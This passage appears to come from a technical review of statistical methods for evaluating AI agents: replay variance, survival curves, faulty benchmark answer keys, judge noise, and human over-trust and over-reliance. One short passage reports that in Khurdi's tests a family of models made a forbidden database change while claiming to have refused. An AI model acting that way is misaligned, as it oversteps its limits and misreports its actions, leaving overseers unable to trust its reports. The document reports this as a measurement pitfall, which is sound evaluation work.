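When estimating an average, extra runs are best used on new tasks. With 100 tasks, even unlimited replays and wordings would only reduce the error to 3.7 points. In Miller's example, where pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of replays can cut it by more than two thirds.

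But testers can't measure consistency by running 400 tasks once each. They need at least two replays of the same wording, and replays of several wordings to separate the effect of wording from chance. Replays also take less work than new tasks if people have to write and check every task by hand. A company that cares only about its own 100 recurring chores isn't sampling from a larger pool, so variation between tasks doesn't add to its standard error. If it ran each chore once in each of four wordings, its standard error would be 1.6 points instead of 4.1.

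Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can backfire. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. Miller shows that this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero, repeating the run can't reduce it.

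Related questions cause a different error. If ten questions concern one passage, a model that misreads it may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, attributes the threefold difference to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it for questions that share a passage. Replays still need the same correction, because treating four replays of each of 100 tasks as 400 independent results makes the reported error too small. *evalci* also points out that when a model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

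To measure the effect of a changed setting, testers should run the same tasks in both settings and compare them task by task. If the pass rates in the two settings vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, and replay noise is negligible, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's text says it cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.)

### Time to the first failure

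For long conversations, a record of when each run first fails is more informative than a single pass rate. A *survival curve* shows the share of runs that have not failed by each turn. Some runs end before they fail, perhaps because the budget ran out, and testers have to decide how to count them.

Suppose a tester starts ten conversations of up to 30 turns. One fails at turn 5, another at turn 10 and two at turn 20. Two stop without a failure after turn 8 and two more after turn 15. The last two reach turn 30 without a failure. At each failure, the tester divides the number of failures by the number of conversations still running, and multiplies the surviving shares together:

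| Turn | Conversations still running | First failures | Share with no failure so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 90% × 6/7 = 77% |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 77% × 2/4 = 39% |

This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. A conversation that stops at turn 15 counts as evidence about the first 15 turns but not later ones. Simpler methods give different answers for the share that would survive to turn 30. Counting the stopped conversations as successes gives 60%, leaving them out gives 33%, and counting them as failures gives 20%. Peng and colleagues multiply the success rates of each stage to get the rate for a full run, which also produces a survival curve, with stages in place of turns.

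The method assumes that conversations stop for reasons unrelated to how well they are going. If users give up on conversations that have started to go wrong, the curve will be too high. In the tests with instructions split over several messages, each conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so stopping was a sign of success. When it isn't clear what a stopped run means, testers can report limits on the result. Khurdi counted a crashed run as damage if the agent had already made a harmful change, and also calculated a pessimistic figure that counted every crash as damage.

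A survival curve ignores everything after the first failure, so it suits errors that nobody can undo, such as a payment to the wrong person. For a document that the model can still repair, the final quality matters more, but an average of final scores can hide a few very bad runs. Suppose one system scores 90 on all 20 of its runs, while another scores 100 on 18 runs and 0 on two. Both average 90. Reporting the worst run or the lowest tenth of runs would reveal the difference, provided there are enough runs. If one run in ten goes very badly, a test with five runs will include no such run 59% of the time.

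### Faults in the test

Mistakes in the test can look like mistakes by the system. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked by hand every airline and retail task in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In one airline task, the answer key required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation, which the customer didn't want, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Of the 50 airline instructions, 31 also lacked necessary detail. For example, an instruction might have the customer pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and the benchmark accepted only one.

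Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited airline scores to roughly 70%. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original airline tasks and 78.9% on the corrected version. Fairer grading explains only part of this rise, because clearer instructions also make the tasks easier.

Rabanser and colleagues, who cite the audit for errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, left those tasks out instead of using the corrected versions. Their public scoreboard is called HAL. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original test lists 13 agents on all 50 tasks, and Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the clean version lists 13 agents on the other 26. These are the averages:

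| Average over 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Predictability rose most because an agent that solves a task and reports that it is confident looks overconfident when a wrong answer key fails it. Consistency didn't change on average, perhaps because some faults raise it and others lower it. A wrong key can make a good agent fail every time, which counts as perfectly consistent. An agent that must guess between two credit cards will pass about half the time, which counts as inconsistent even though both choices are reasonable.

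The outcome scores on these pages seem to predate the correction to the consistency formula. Each equals a whole number of tasks divided by 50 or 26. For example, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives 0.538 on the clean tasks, which is 14/26. The scores therefore probably show the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result. If so, agents still had mixed results on about half the tasks after the faulty ones were removed, so bad tasks don't explain most of the inconsistency.

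Noisy judges also make stable systems look unstable. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct attempts, a system that is always right will get mixed grades on 14% of tasks when it attempts each task three times. In ShellBench, people checked 80 of the AI judge's failing verdicts on single criteria and disagreed with 16. One such mistake could fail a whole attempt because ShellBench's grading is all-or-nothing. Grading the same output several times shows how much of the variation comes from the judge.

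A judge that reads only the agent's messages can also miss real failures. In Khurdi's tests, one family of models made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused. Anyone grading the text would have recorded a safe refusal, but the database showed the change.

Cuadron and colleagues also measured which differences in an agent's steps most affect success, separating steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from steps that only look up information. With GPT-5 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 87%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by about 4%, which could have been chance. Part of this contrast follows from the grading, since τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one. Still, the contrast is a good reason to give changes more weight than lookups when measuring how consistently an agent works.

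### Predicted against observed success

With a clean test and enough runs, a joint study could work as follows:

1. Researchers draw a few short outputs from a system at random, including any failures, and show them to evaluators. Each evaluator gets a different sample.
2. Evaluators predict how often the system will succeed on fresh replays of the same tasks, at a later turn, and after a change of wording or tools.
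3. Researchers run the system many times in each condition.
4. They subtract the observed success rate from the average prediction.

In an invented example, people over-trust one system, which writes smoothly, and under-trust another, which makes an obvious mistake in many of the samples.

| | Predicted | Observed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-trusted system, fresh replay | 92% | 80% | +12 |
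| Over-trusted system, turn 20 | 88% | 45% | +43 |
| Over-trusted system, changed wording | 85% | 60% | +25 |
| Under-trusted system, fresh replay | 60% | 85% | −25 |
| Under-trusted system, turn 20 | 45% | 80% | −35 |
| Under-trusted system, changed wording | 50% | 78% | −28 |

The table also separates beliefs about how good a system is from beliefs about how steady it is. Evaluators expected the over-trusted system to lose 4 points between a fresh replay and turn 20, but it lost 35. Of their 43-point overestimate at turn 20, 31 points came from expecting too much steadiness, and 12 were already present on a fresh replay. They expected the under-trusted system to lose 15 points, but it lost only 5, so they underestimated its steadiness as well as its quality.

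The precision of these measurements depends on the size of the study. Suppose 50 evaluators make predictions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each condition has 100 independent runs. The margin of error is then about 11 points for the 43-point difference and about 10 for the 12-point difference, so the smaller difference is only just distinguishable from chance. The margins are wider if the 100 runs come from only a few tasks.

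Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average, so researchers should also report the average size of the errors. To encourage honest predictions, they can reduce an evaluator's pay by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure). Someone who believes the chance of success is 70% would expect to lose 0.21 on average by saying so and 0.25 by claiming 90%. Rabanser and colleagues score agents' confidence with the same penalty, so a study could compare people's predictions with the agent's on the same runs.

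Evaluators can reason well and still be wrong about a system. Someone who initially treats every success rate as equally likely should predict a rate of 6/7, or 86%, after seeing five successes in five attempts. If the true rate is 60%, the prediction is too high because the sample was lucky. Such luck should roughly cancel out across many random samples and systems, so predictions that still exceed the true rates on average would show that people expect too much. If a vendor chose the samples as demonstrations, the difference also includes the effect of that choice.

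Wrong answer keys would distort the result too. If evaluators predicted 62% for the 13 agents on τ-bench, they would be right about the tasks with correct answer keys but would seem to over-trust the agents by 18 points on the full set.

Several studies have carried out or proposed parts of this design:

| Study | Prediction | Compared with | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vafa and colleagues | People's estimate for a new question after seeing one answer | Whether models answered correctly | Replays and later turns |
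| Steyvers and colleagues | People's confidence in the answer they saw | Whether that answer was right | Any further run |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' forecast of the time AI would save | Measured working time | Success on repeated runs |
| Peng and colleagues | Full-run success calculated from short stages | Success in full runs | Human predictions, and any measurements of their own |

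The survey by Vafa and colleagues comes closest on the human side, because it asked people to predict beyond what they had seen, and the proposal by Peng and colleagues comes closest on the system side. A study would combine the two if evaluators watched the agent complete one stage and then gave their own prediction of full-run success.

### Belief and action

Over-trust is a belief, while *over-reliance* is something people do: they accept output that is wrong. The two need separate formulas:

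over-trust = average predicted success rate − observed success rate

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

Under-reliance is the share of right answers that people reject. Suppose an assistant gives 200 answers, 160 of them right, and its user correctly expects 80% to be right. The user accepts 150 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Over-trust is zero, but over-reliance is 30/40, or 75%, because knowing the assistant's overall accuracy doesn't help the user pick out the wrong answers. Under-reliance is 10/160, or about 6%. An accountant might believe the same assistant is right 99% of the time but check every figure because the firm requires it. Her over-trust is 19 points, and if she catches every error, her over-reliance is zero.

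The measured rate of over-trust depends on the denominator. The same 30 accepted errors are 75% of the AI's wrong answers but 15% of all its answers. A stricter measure counts only cases in which people had the right answer before they saw the AI's, then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This excludes people who would have been wrong anyway, but researchers have to collect everyone's answer before showing them the AI's, which may make people think harder.

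Accepting a wrong answer isn't always a bad decision either, because checking takes time and effort. With the assembly-line game's payoffs (4 cents gained for accepting a correct verdict, 16 lost for a wrong one), accepting makes money on average only if the AI is right more than 80% of the time. Evaluators who expected the over-trusted system to be right 88% of the time at turn 20 would accept its verdicts and, at its true rate of 45%, lose $7.00 per hundred. Evaluators who expected 60% from the under-trusted system on a fresh replay would do the work themselves and miss out on $1.00 per hundred. The first belief is off by 43 points and the second by 25, but the first mistake costs seven times as much.

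In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the share of testers who failed to refuse is an over-reliance rate, but the published results don't include what the testers expected of the agent. A study could measure both by first asking people to predict how well an agent will perform at early and late turns, then giving them real decisions with a few known errors at each stage. If people predicted a decline at later turns but still accepted more errors there, correcting their beliefs would not be enough to prevent over-reliance.
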